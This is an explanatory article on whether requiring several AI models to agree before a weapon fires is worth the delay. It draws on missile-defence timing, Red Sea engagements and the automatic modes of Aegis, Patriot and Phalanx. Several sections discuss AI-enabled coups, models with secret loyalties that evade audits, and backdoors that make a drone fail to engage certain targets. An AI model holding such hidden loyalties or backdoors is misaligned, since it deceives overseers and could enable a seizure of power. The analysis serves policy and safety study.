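# Requiring several AI models to agree before a weapon fires: the cost in time

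## The proposal and why time is the objection to it

A concurrence requirement is a rule that a weapon may not fire, or a jammer transmit, until several AI models from different developers have assessed the same target and enough of them agree that it should. No public account describes a fielded weapon that works this way.

The proposal to require several AI models to agree before a weapon fires comes from the worry that a person who controlled a largely automated army could use it to take over a country, because nobody inside the army would be left to refuse. The rule might also catch ordinary mistakes, such as firing on a friendly aircraft. The obvious objection is that agreement takes time, and a battery facing an incoming missile has very little.

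The Pentagon is already planning for automated forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on guidance for setting up the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

### Why one loyal machine is a problem

Seizing power by force has always required accomplices. Tom Davidson explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that in a military coup the military carries out the takeover under the direction of some people within it. Those people need soldiers to go along, and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They argue that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted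 military coup because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An army of machines would lack this safeguard unless somebody built it in.

The report considers a future with AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It describes four ways a small group could then use automated force against its own country. Requiring several models to agree would help prevent some of these much more than others.

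In the report's example of open loyalty, tension with a rival state pushes officials to buy combat robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must have the robots' obedience, and the developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out the illegal order. A second developer's model would stop them only if it had different instructions. If the same office writes the specification for every model, models from three different developers will all be obedient and will vote the same way.

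The case for concurrence is much stronger against secret loyalty, where a model passes its tests and appears to serve the army while advancing someone else's interests, most likely those of an executive at the company that built it. Models from other companies would probably not share that loyalty, and their refusal would block the shot. This matters only if testing cannot find the loyalty beforehand. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) offers some evidence on this. It describes the first test models that researchers deliberately built with secret loyalties, at three sizes. Audits that looked only at the models' behaviour mostly missed the loyalty. They did better once the auditors knew whom the model served, though still not well. Checking the training data reliably picked out the planted examples. A military that can inspect a developer's data therefore has a defence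 that adds no delay at the moment of firing, and a vote is most useful where the military lacks that access.

A vote forces a hacker to break into several models instead of one, which helps if the models have different weaknesses. Forethought warns that they may not, because if one company's AI is far ahead at military engineering, it may design most of the weapons, and they will share its flaws. A vote does nothing about the remaining route, a secret private build-up of drones, because whoever builds a private army will leave the voting out.

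Other researchers have taken up the argument. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, gives much the same list of routes and cites the Forethought work for it. But this is agreement about a forecast, since nobody has yet staged a coup with autonomous weapons. The case for concurrence therefore has to depend on the reasoning.

### What the 2025 report recommends, and the further step

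Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and sketches two ways to do this. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large force could act as a single unit but follow an order only after several people had approved it. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

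The report also recommends that militaries develop their AI with systems from several independent AI projects. Its appendix calls part of this "balance of production", meaning that several suppliers provide the autonomous weapons, so a supplier that subverted its own share would still lack the force for a coup. The report notes that suppliers who all rely on one company's AI count as a single supplier for this purpose. As a backstop, it suggests a hard-coded remote off-switch that humans control and that does not depend on a neural network behaving well.

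None of this is a vote before each shot. Officials who approve an order may be approving a mission with hundreds of shots, and a purchasing rule applies long before anybody fires. The report comes closest to concurrence in a passage on the dangers of a single national AI project, which says that several comparable projects could deploy systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings. But monitoring can happen after a weapon fires, while concurrence requires the other models' approval beforehand.

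One reason to require agreement before a weapon fires is that a coup may need little force. The report notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening, so a supplier with a quarter of the country's armed drones might have enough. Spreading authority over orders does not restrain a secretly loyal weapon, because it will fire without properly signed orders. A lock on the trigger would restrain it, provided the lock can be trusted. Some component has to count the models' votes and release the weapon, and whoever controls that component controls the weapon, so it should be simple enough for people to inspect, like the off-switch.

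A vote on each shot adds a delay every time. Buying from several suppliers adds no delay when a missile appears, and neither does a chain of command that approved the mission last week.

### Concurrence and its neighbours

Human approval is the safeguard most people think of, and the Pentagon uses it to classify weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can act alone while a person watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The categories depend on policy as well as engineering. For example, Anduril's Altius drone can run an entire mission by itself, but its operators reportedly still make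 the final decision.

Concurrence is a requirement on the software, so it can be combined with any of these arrangements for the person. Three models might have to agree before an operator sees a recommendation to fire, or their agreement might replace the operator altogether. Replacing the operator is far more contentious, and Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a reason, which is that no model can take responsibility for the decision. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

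The story is also a problem for concurrence, because every input agreed and the result was still fratricide, meaning fire that hits one's own or an allied force. Several AI models can likewise make the same mistake, for instance when one bad sensor feed misleads all of them. Engineers worry a good deal about such shared-cause failures, because the number of models that agree is then almost no evidence that the answer is right.

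Running one program on three computers is a much weaker safeguard than concurrence, though it may look similar from the outside. It protects against a broken computer, but if the program contains an error or a hidden loyalty, all three copies will share it and still agree.

Under concurrence, all the models answer the same question, whether this weapon may fire at this object now, so if one wrongly approves, the others can still block the shot. Dividing the work so that one program follows the target, another classifies it and another assigns a weapon is not concurrence, because each program takes the previous one's output as given. If the classifier labels an airliner a bomber, the next program will assign an interceptor to it even when that program is working correctly.

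### One engagement from start to finish

Picture a missile battery that guards an airfield. An object comes in low, and the battery goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Detection.** The radar picks up an echo that stands out from the background. It could be a missile, a light aircraft or a flock of birds.
2. **Tracking.** Further echoes let the computer estimate where the object is and where it is heading. This running estimate is called a track. It becomes usable once it is accurate enough to act on.
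3. **Identification.** The system sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply, a method known as identification friend or foe (IFF). It also compares the object's speed, height and route with those of known traffic. A missing reply proves little, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too.
4. **Decision.** The crew, or software with preset criteria, judges whether the object is a threat, whether the rules allow firing and which weapon to use.
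5. **Launch.** The interceptor leaves the battery and has to fly out to meet the target.
6. **Assessment.** The sensors check whether the interceptor destroyed the target. If it missed, the battery may have time for another shot.

The models would vote at the end of the decision step, immediately before launch. They could start work earlier, while the track was still forming, but they could not finish until the evidence they needed had arrived. A second shot would need a second vote, unless the first approval covered both.

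Whether the battery has time for a vote depends on its decision latency and the time available. Decision latency is the time from having a usable track to having permission to act. The time available is the longest decision latency that still lets the defence stop the threat at an acceptable distance. If the battery takes *L* seconds to decide without a vote, and the vote adds *V* seconds, it has time for the vote when *L* + *V* is no more than the time available. When the sum is larger, the likely result is a leaker, a real threat that gets past the defence. Without the vote, the risk shifts towards false engagements, in which the battery fires on something that was never a valid target.

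Some air defences already have automatic modes, in which the system engages whatever meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that when such systems caused tragic accidents, people could still understand the logic afterwards. Trained models are less predictable in unfamiliar conditions. A vote among them would therefore add a new kind of component to the firing decision as well as an extra check.

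### Who can say no

Under unanimity, every model must approve, so each has a veto, meaning it can block the shot alone. Under a quorum, a set number must approve, such as two of three, in which case no model has a veto.

Requiring more approvals makes it harder for an attacker to make the weapon fire but easier to stop it from firing. If the rule requires *k* approvals from *n* models, a plotter who wants the weapon to fire must control *k* models, while a saboteur who wants to stop it from firing must control *n* − *k* + 1. With three models and a unanimous rule, the plotter must control all three, but the saboteur needs only one. If the rule requires two approvals out of three, each of them must control two.

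*AI Integrity* (2026) describes how a foreign state might sabotage an autonomous drone by planting a backdoor, so that it behaves normally in testing but fails to engage anything carrying that state's markers. If a model with this backdoor is part of a unanimous vote, no weapon that needs its approval will fire at those targets. Unanimity is therefore the voting rule that protects best against a coup and worst against this kind of sabotage.

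Soldiers have a different objection to software that can refuse. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, objects to "insubordination by algorithm", in which AI exceeds its commander's intent by doing things nobody programmed or anticipated. A model that withholds approval because a target fails criteria its commanders wrote is not insubordinate in that sense. But no list of criteria will anticipate every coup, and a model would have to use its own judgement to recognise one the list missed. Forethought concedes that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements, so the objection has some force here.

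American policy has moved towards using several AI suppliers, but not towards having their models vote. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors quickly. According to a Fudan University analysis that cites press reports, the Pentagon has authorised eight firms for its classified networks to prevent "AI vendor lock". NSPM-11 also tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. An arrangement that let a developer withhold its model's vote remotely would plainly violate this requirement. Running the model on the military's own computers, under a voting rule set by the military, looks compatible, although the memorandum does not address the case. The rules that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 do not mention agreement among models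 either. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, manual fail-safes and records of how systems select targets.

### The two questions

The objection to a vote among AI models is that it might take longer than an engagement allows. Human checking is already under strain, and Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a September hearing in Washington where this was the complaint. A vote among machines is attractive partly because it might keep up where a person cannot. Whether it would depends on which models vote and how long each takes.

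Rivals' speed might also lead a military to drop the rule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats speed as a decisive advantage in war and argues that the pressure to match it gradually erodes human decision-making. Forethought expects military competition to drive the deployment of military AI in general. A commander who believes the enemy's weapons fire without waiting has a reason to turn off the vote.

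Waiting for several models to agree might take too long in missile defence but hardly matter for armed robots outside a parliament, which are more useful for a coup than missile defences are. The rule might still be rejected over a delay too short to lose a single engagement, if commanders believed that the other side had no such rule.

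## How much time an engagement allows

The time available to a battery is mostly a matter of distances and speeds.

Suppose a radar detects a missile at range *R*, flying straight towards the battery at speed *v*, and the crew launches an interceptor *t* seconds later. By then the missile has covered a distance *vt*, so it is *R* − *vt* away. If the interceptor averages a speed *u*, the two approach each other at *u* + *v* and meet after (*R* − *vt*)/(*u* + *v*) seconds. In that time the interceptor has flown

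*D* = (*R* − *vt*) × *u*/(*u* + *v*),

which is the distance from the battery at which the intercept happens. Each further second of delay brings the intercept *uv*/(*u* + *v*) metres closer.

There is a limit to how close it can come. An interceptor needs some distance to steer, and the wreckage of a missile that breaks up very near a ship can still hit the ship. If *D* is the closest acceptable intercept, the latest moment to launch is

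*t* = (*R* − *D*)/*v* − *D*/*u*.

The first term is the time the missile takes to fly from the point of detection to the closest acceptable intercept point, and the second is the time the interceptor takes to reach that point. The time left to decide is a little less than *t*, because the radar must first turn a detection into a usable track and the launcher takes a moment to fire.

### A missile that skims the sea

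Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the water so that the curve of the Earth hides them. A common approximation puts the radar horizon, in kilometres, at 4.12 × (√*a* + √*m*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. With an antenna at 16 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 25.7 km.

The figures below assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses that horizon, the interceptor averages 900 m/s, and the closest acceptable intercept is at 2 km. These assumptions are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship. The slower missile flies a little below the speed of sound, and the other flies at three times that speed.

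| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 86 s | 29 s |
| Intercept range if the crew launches at once | 19.3 km | 12.9 km |
| Intercept range lost per second of delay | 225 m | 450 m |
| Latest launch, if one shot is enough | 77 s | 24 s |
| Latest first launch that leaves time for a second shot | 67 s | 10 s |

If forming the track and firing the launcher together take five seconds, the crew has about 72 seconds to decide in the slow case and 19 in the fast one. Doubling the interceptor's speed would add only about one second, because it already flies 2 km in 2.2 seconds.

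The last row assumes that the crew waits to see whether the first interceptor hit, then takes five seconds to assess the result and authorise another. Keeping a second shot in reserve reduces the available time by ten seconds against the slow missile and by more than half against the fast one. If assessing and authorising took ten seconds instead of five, there would be no time for a second shot at the fast missile, even if the first interceptor launched at the instant of detection.

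A concurrence vote before every shot uses up time more than once. Against the fast missile, each extra second between the shots forces the first launch two seconds earlier, and a one-second vote before the first shot takes another second. A one-second vote before each shot therefore uses three of the ten seconds. Each vote could last about three seconds at most, leaving no time for the track or any other part of the first decision. A ship could avoid this delay by firing two interceptors together on a single vote, if it can spare the missiles.

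The formula overstates the defence's time in some ways, because real interceptors start from rest and may have to turn, and some missiles weave. The formula also assumes that the missile is coming towards the ship that fires. A destroyer protecting a merchant ship several miles away may have to hit a missile crossing its path, and may have less time to do it.

### What crews in the Red Sea had

The Houthis, the militia that controls much of Yemen, began firing at ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Their weapons included drones, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles, which climb high and come down on a ship at several times the speed of sound. According to the US Navy, nobody had used ballistic missiles against ships before. American captains have given unusually specific accounts of how long they had to respond.

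Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney said that responding to a ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and whether they could reach it, and make sure nobody was out on deck. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he saw these missiles one to two minutes out and had nine to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*).

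Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of US forces in the region, told the same programme that the missiles travel at about 3,000 miles an hour, so a missile one to two minutes out is roughly 80 to 160 km away. Most of those one to two minutes were evidently not available for deciding. The ship's computers need some of the time to work out where the missile is heading, and the interceptor needs some to reach it. Neither captain gave a breakdown. Robertson's figure also describes how long the crew took to respond, and they could perhaps have waited longer and still hit the missile. If Smith's nine to 15 seconds is taken at face value, though, a three-second vote would use up between a fifth and a third of it.

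Crews already have time for some consultation in these engagements. *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, draws on a visit by Associated Press journalists to the destroyer USS Laboon in June 2024. It reports that the ship's sailors sometimes had seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire. Conferring is less strict than requiring every party to approve, but crews evidently thought it worth the time.

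The closest call came in January 2024, when a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. The ship shot it down with its last line of defence, a radar-directed 20-millimetre cannon called the Phalanx. According to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 300 m/s would take about 40 seconds to get from eight miles away to one, and six seconds to cover the last nautical mile.

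The public evidence does not support blaming a slow decision for the ship's use of its cannon. A defence official would not tell Navy Times why the ship had to use it. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to the newspaper that the missile might have come in low, so the radar detected it late. The crew may also have fired at it with longer-range weapons and missed. Only a slow decision would be evidence against requiring a vote in particular, although late detection or an early miss would also have left less time for one.

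These accounts describe individual shots, and an attack can last much longer. According to the U.S. Navy, the USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over ten hours on October 19, 2023. In November, Bahtic (2026) reported in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that the destroyer USS Spruance had shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its latest deployment.

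### Threats that allow less time, and more

Armoured vehicles face the shortest engagements. Some carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming grenade or missile and fire something at it before it strikes. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at an average speed of 250 m/s arrives in 0.4 seconds, and the system has to detect it, decide and fire in that time. An anti-tank missile at the same speed from 3 km away would take 12 seconds. These figures, like those in the sea-skimming example, are calculated from round numbers. They suggest that a vote that would cause a negligible delay on a ship might be impossible on a tank.

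A short-range artillery rocket that averages 300 m/s along a 10 km path is in the air for about 33 seconds. If a propeller drone flying at 50 m/s were detected at 25.7 km, the same distance as the sea-skimming missile, the defence could delay launch by nearly eight minutes. Against a swarm, it would have to divide that time among many targets.

How much time a ship has against a hypersonic weapon, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, depends on the weapon's altitude as well as its speed. One flying 5 metres above the sea at 1,700 m/s would leave the ship in the earlier example about 12 seconds to launch. But a hypersonic glider spends much of its flight at high altitude. At 30 km, it would cross the same antenna's horizon about 730 km away and, at 1,500 m/s, take eight minutes to arrive. A ship's radar may well be too weak to detect it at that distance, in which case the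 sensor's range limits the time available.

For short-range ballistic missiles, Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, an MIT course presentation, gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud and six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein. The presentation also sets out how long the crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, would take before launch:

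- about 20 seconds for detection
- 10 to 60 seconds for an officer to verify the launch, check where the missile will land and identify the target
- about 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor

The steps add up to 50 to 100 seconds, and a vote would fall within the middle one, which already varies by 50 seconds. These rough figures come from a student's slides that are more than 20 years old, so they are a better guide to the scale than to a Patriot battery today.

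A defence that sees a ballistic missile early may also have time to spare because an interceptor with limited reach cannot hit the missile until it has come close. Launching sooner gains nothing. If the models can finish their vote while the missile is still out of reach, the vote does not reduce the range at which the interceptor can hit it.

### Intercepting a missile while its engines burn

The best published evidence on how a delay of a few seconds affects an engagement comes from studies of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a flight time of about 40 minutes from North Korea to Boston. The missile's engines burn during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for current missiles. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less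 than a minute.

The long middle phase would leave ample time for a vote, but decoys are a problem there. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon can travel alongside a real warhead and look much like it. Destroying the missile during boost, before it releases any decoys, avoids this. That is why President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield, since renamed Golden Dome, calls for interceptors in orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, oppose the idea as expensive and easy to circumvent.

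A defence can use very little of a missile's boost phase. Solid-fuel missiles are harder to intercept because they burn faster than liquid-fuel ones. The American Physical Society assumes that satellites detect a solid-fuel missile 30 seconds after launch and that the defence needs another 15 seconds to estimate where to send an interceptor. For much of the United States, the interceptor must hit no later than 165 seconds after launch. That leaves 120 seconds for both the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight.

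The study defines decision time as any extra time, after the first estimate of the trajectory, that the defence uses to check what it has detected, in case the object is a different kind of missile or a deliberate trick, or the defensive system itself has a fault. Decision time is very close to decision latency, and a vote among AI models would be part of it. The study then estimates how many interceptors would have to be in orbit with and without 30 seconds of decision time.

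| Attack from North Korea | Interceptors, no decision time | Interceptors, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Four liquid-fuel missiles | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The defense needs so many interceptors because satellites in low orbit keep moving. At any moment most are over the wrong part of the Earth, and one must always be close enough to reach the missile. Delay reduces the distance each interceptor can cover, and the area it protects shrinks with the square of that distance. Against a solid-fuel missile, 30 seconds of decision time cuts the interceptor's flight from 120 seconds to 90. At constant speed, that would shrink the protected area by 44 percent. The true loss is larger because the interceptor spends part of its flight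 accelerating.

A vote among AI models might take much less than 30 seconds. The study gives no figures in between, but an inverse-square curve through its two numbers for ten solid-fuel missiles gives a rough estimate. A one-second vote would require about 360 more interceptors, and a five-second vote about 1,900. The study's cost figures work out at roughly $20 million to $33 million per interceptor, so a one-second vote would cost $7 billion to $12 billion. The study acknowledges that cheap commercial launches could reduce this by a factor of ten or more, but the delay would still be very expensive.

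Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, gave slightly higher numbers in a later conference talk, *The "Golden Dome"* (2026). He said that with 30 seconds of decision time, the defense would need 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten. He also warned that a system with so little time to decide would be more likely to fire by mistake.

A designer could instead keep the number of satellites fixed and make each interceptor faster, which requires more fuel. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculates that if 2,000 satellites were spread evenly along their orbits, each would weigh 855 kg with no decision time and 2,490 kg with 30 seconds. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had proposed 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each, which Wright concludes would be too light to do the job.

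Interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea face the same trade-off. According to the American Physical Society, 30 seconds of decision time would shorten the reach of a fast interceptor by about 120 km against a liquid-fuel missile and about 135 km against a solid-fuel one. In the solid-fuel case, that leaves no location where the interceptor would be safe and could still reach the missile in time.

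There are strong reasons to wait before firing, despite the appeal of firing instantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) objected to an earlier set of boost-phase scenarios because nobody can tell, early in the flight, whether a rocket is an ICBM or a satellite launcher. Wright notes that between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than 10 km in height and range, so the defence learns little about what it is. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which confirms whether it uses solid fuel and narrows down its path.

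Three AI models that voted at 45 seconds would all be judging the same thin evidence, and their agreement would not make up for the half-minute of observation they had missed. The slow part of a careful decision here is waiting for evidence about the missile, and voting adds to the delay only if the models need more time after that evidence arrives.

The short time available also constrains human approval. A 2012 National Academies study concluded that a commander on the spot would need authority in advance to launch as soon as the sensors detected a threatening missile. Interceptors may also be able to launch before the defence knows exactly where to aim. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) simulated interceptors that vary their thrust and correct their course as better tracking data arrive, and found that early launch could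 substantially reduce the number of interceptors needed. Wright argues that launching too early wastes fuel on corrections, so the disagreement depends partly on whether engineers can build variable-thrust motors. Priedhorsky and Wells also leave open how to detect a missile launch reliably that early, and their interceptors still have to wait until the system has identified a threat.

### Seeing the threat sooner

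"Time-critical" therefore covers everything from a grenade that arrives in under half a second to a warhead that coasts for 20 minutes or more, a more than thousandfold difference in time. A two-second vote would finish after the grenade had arrived but would use a negligible part of the warhead's coasting time. Even among missiles aimed at ships, the missile's speed alone changed the time to launch by a factor of three in the worked example.

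Detecting a missile earlier adds time, just as deciding faster does. In the formula, every extra kilometre of detection range adds 1/*v* to the time available, which is 3.3 seconds against a missile at 300 m/s and 1.1 seconds against one at 900 m/s. Raising the example ship's antenna from 16 metres to 22 would move the horizon out by nearly 3 km, enough to allow a three-second vote even against the faster missile. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres above the ship would have a horizon of about 235 km and could give more than four minutes' warning of the faster missile. The ship would still have to receive the aircraft's track and treat it as reliable enough to fire on.

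Satellites might do the same for missiles that fly higher. The Mitchell Institute (2022) proposed a network in several orbits that would track manoeuvring missiles throughout their flight and pass targeting data to the defences almost immediately. For the boost phase, the American Physical Society thinks better sensors and machine learning might speed up both trajectory estimates and the decision to fire, but nobody has yet established by how much.

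In the Red Sea, Houthi behavior gave crews some warning. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told *60 Minutes* that crews would detect a surveillance drone and a missile would follow five or ten minutes later. The models could be running and checking local air traffic before the missile appeared, though the warning would not show whether a particular track was hostile. Preparation can also start hours earlier. In the six to nine hours before one attack on the destroyer USS Stockdale, its sailors used threat analysis from a naval base to adjust their radar at least three times, according to Cooper's account in Defense One (2025).

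Attackers can shorten the time a defence has to respond, and flying low over the sea already does this. Defense One (2026) carried a warning that Russia, China and North Korea would respond to boost-phase interceptors by building missiles that burn out faster. Wright cites Defense Department studies which found that an ICBM's boosters could burn out in less than a minute. The defence would then have at most 15 seconds between its first estimate of the trajectory and the end of the burn, and an interceptor hundreds of kilometres away could not arrive in time even if the decision to fire were instantaneous.

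## What the automatic modes of Aegis, Patriot and close-in guns decide

The automatic modes of air defences are fast because people make most of the decision in advance. Hours or days before an attack, a crew describes to the system what it may shoot at, and during the attack the software checks whether an object fits that description. Three American systems that work this way are Aegis on warships, Patriot on land, and Phalanx, the close-in gun that saved USS Gravely.

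Most of the public detail about these automatic modes is old. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Aegis and Patriot modes but relies on a 1991 Navy training manual, a 2003 thesis and a 1987 Army manual. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the same two ways of firing a Patriot, so the broad division of work between crew and software has probably lasted, though the details may well have changed.

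### Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radars to its computers and missiles and can track hundreds of aircraft at a time. The crew uses if-then rules, called doctrine statements, to control how Aegis reacts to them. An invented example is a rule to fire at any object that is within 20 nautical miles, is flying towards the ship at more than 500 knots, is below 1,000 feet, and has not answered the IFF challenge. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for ship combat-system manuals, describes people inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

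Kahn and colleagues list five kinds of doctrine for Aegis:

- IFF doctrine challenges aircraft in an area that the crew has chosen.
- Identification doctrine labels a track friend, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, course and IFF reply. Crews typically use it to pick out airliners, which fly predictably.
- Drop-Track doctrine removes tracks from the display if they look like rain or other clutter.
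- Auto SM doctrine, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who fire by hand.
- Auto-Special doctrine fires at any track that meets the crew's criteria unless somebody stops it.

A ship can therefore automate some of the work without letting the software fire. With Auto-Special on, however, the software checks within seconds whether a track meets the criteria and, if it does, fires a missile. People have already decided how close, fast and low an object must be, and that the situation is dangerous enough to turn the mode on. One member of the watch, the combat systems coordinator, enters the statements and switches them on and off. During the engagement, the crew decides only whether to stop it.

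Popular descriptions often leave out the criteria. According to *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, an anonymous web page, Auto-Special lets the ship engage every threat it detects. The page also describes the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as a famous case of an autonomous weapon misidentifying its target, but people made the decision to fire when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner in 1988, killing 290. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly, identifying a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

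How often ships use Auto-Special is not public. The two captains who described nine to 20 seconds of work against missiles in the Red Sea were talking about people making decisions. This suggests that they had not left those shots to the software, though neither said so.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, does not discuss the automatic modes in its recent public reports on Aegis, but it raises doubts about the equipment they depend on. In *Aegis Modernization Program*, its report for fiscal year 2025, the office found one recent version "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. Its judgement of how well that version fights is classified. Testers also kept finding unreliable hardware and unstable software in the display system and the older SPY-1 radar. When the cruiser USS Chosin shared radar data with another ship in a March 2025 exercise, both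 Aegis and the sharing network had problems.

There is even less evidence about Baseline 10, the newest version. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for the previous year describes a March 2024 flight test that failed to collect much of the intended data because of problems with the new radar and with Aegis itself. The Navy expects to keep testing Baseline 10 until 2028.

AI models voting on an Aegis shot would all depend on this equipment, and each model would add another component that can fail. If each of three models works 99 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three are available to vote about 97 percent of the time.

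### Patriot

A Patriot crew chooses separately whether people or software label tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and whether a person must approve each engagement. A battery can therefore identify aircraft automatically and still require the crew to approve every shot.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how a battery engages a target. The radar detects an object and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a missile that homes in on radars. The crew adds what it knows from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort the interceptor in flight.

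Two people do most of this work. According to Bertuccelli, a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the track and fires the missile. If the IFF challenge doesn't identify a track, they can call up its flight history.

Commanders make many of the decisions in advance. Kahn and colleagues list the rules of engagement, the criteria for self-defence, the weapon control status (how freely a unit may fire at aircraft it has not identified) and the airspace control orders (how friendly aircraft should use the airspace). Citing the U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), they say that commanders develop these controls for each theatre of war. Commanders also choose the mode. In the few seconds before an automatic shot, the software applies all these decisions to one track.

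One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard posed little risk to friendly aircraft, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes about identity are much more likely. Hawley also complains that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", because the crew has few chances to influence an engagement while the software is running it.

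Early Army studies found Patriot's automatic logic too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because those engagements were too fast and complicated to run by hand.

The software's classification of a track therefore affects how long anybody has to question it. Kahn and colleagues quote Army guidance from 2002 which warned that the user has very limited time to decide once the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile. If that classification is wrong, it reduces the time available to notice the mistake. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, a Patriot fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and destroyed a friendly jet. To catch such a mistake, voting models would have to check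 the label against the radar data within the short time allowed for a ballistic missile.

### Phalanx

Phalanx can carry out a whole engagement by itself. It has a search radar, a tracking radar and a 20-millimetre gun on one mount, and in automatic mode it works like this:

1. The search radar looks for objects near the ship.
2. The software discards objects that are moving away, objects outside the speed limits the crew has set, and objects whose course cannot take them into the ship.
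3. The tracking radar follows the most urgent of those that remain, and the gun turns towards it.
4. The gun opens fire when the target comes within range.
5. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target. The software measures how far the bullets are missing by and corrects the aim while the gun is still firing.
6. The gun stops when the target is no longer a threat, and the system looks for another.

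Phalanx uses the result of each burst to correct its aim, which engineers call a closed loop. It does not pause for a person's approval, although an operator can order it to hold fire. Phalanx classifies objects by how they move and does not use IFF (identification friend or foe), so a friendly aircraft that flies fast enough towards the ship can meet its criteria.

The crew of a close-in gun mainly decides when to put it in automatic mode. They also set the speed limits, and the installation includes arcs where the gun must not fire because it would hit the ship. All of this can happen hours before an attack. US policy exempts defences like this, which are supervised and respond to time-critical attacks, from the senior review it requires of other autonomous weapons.

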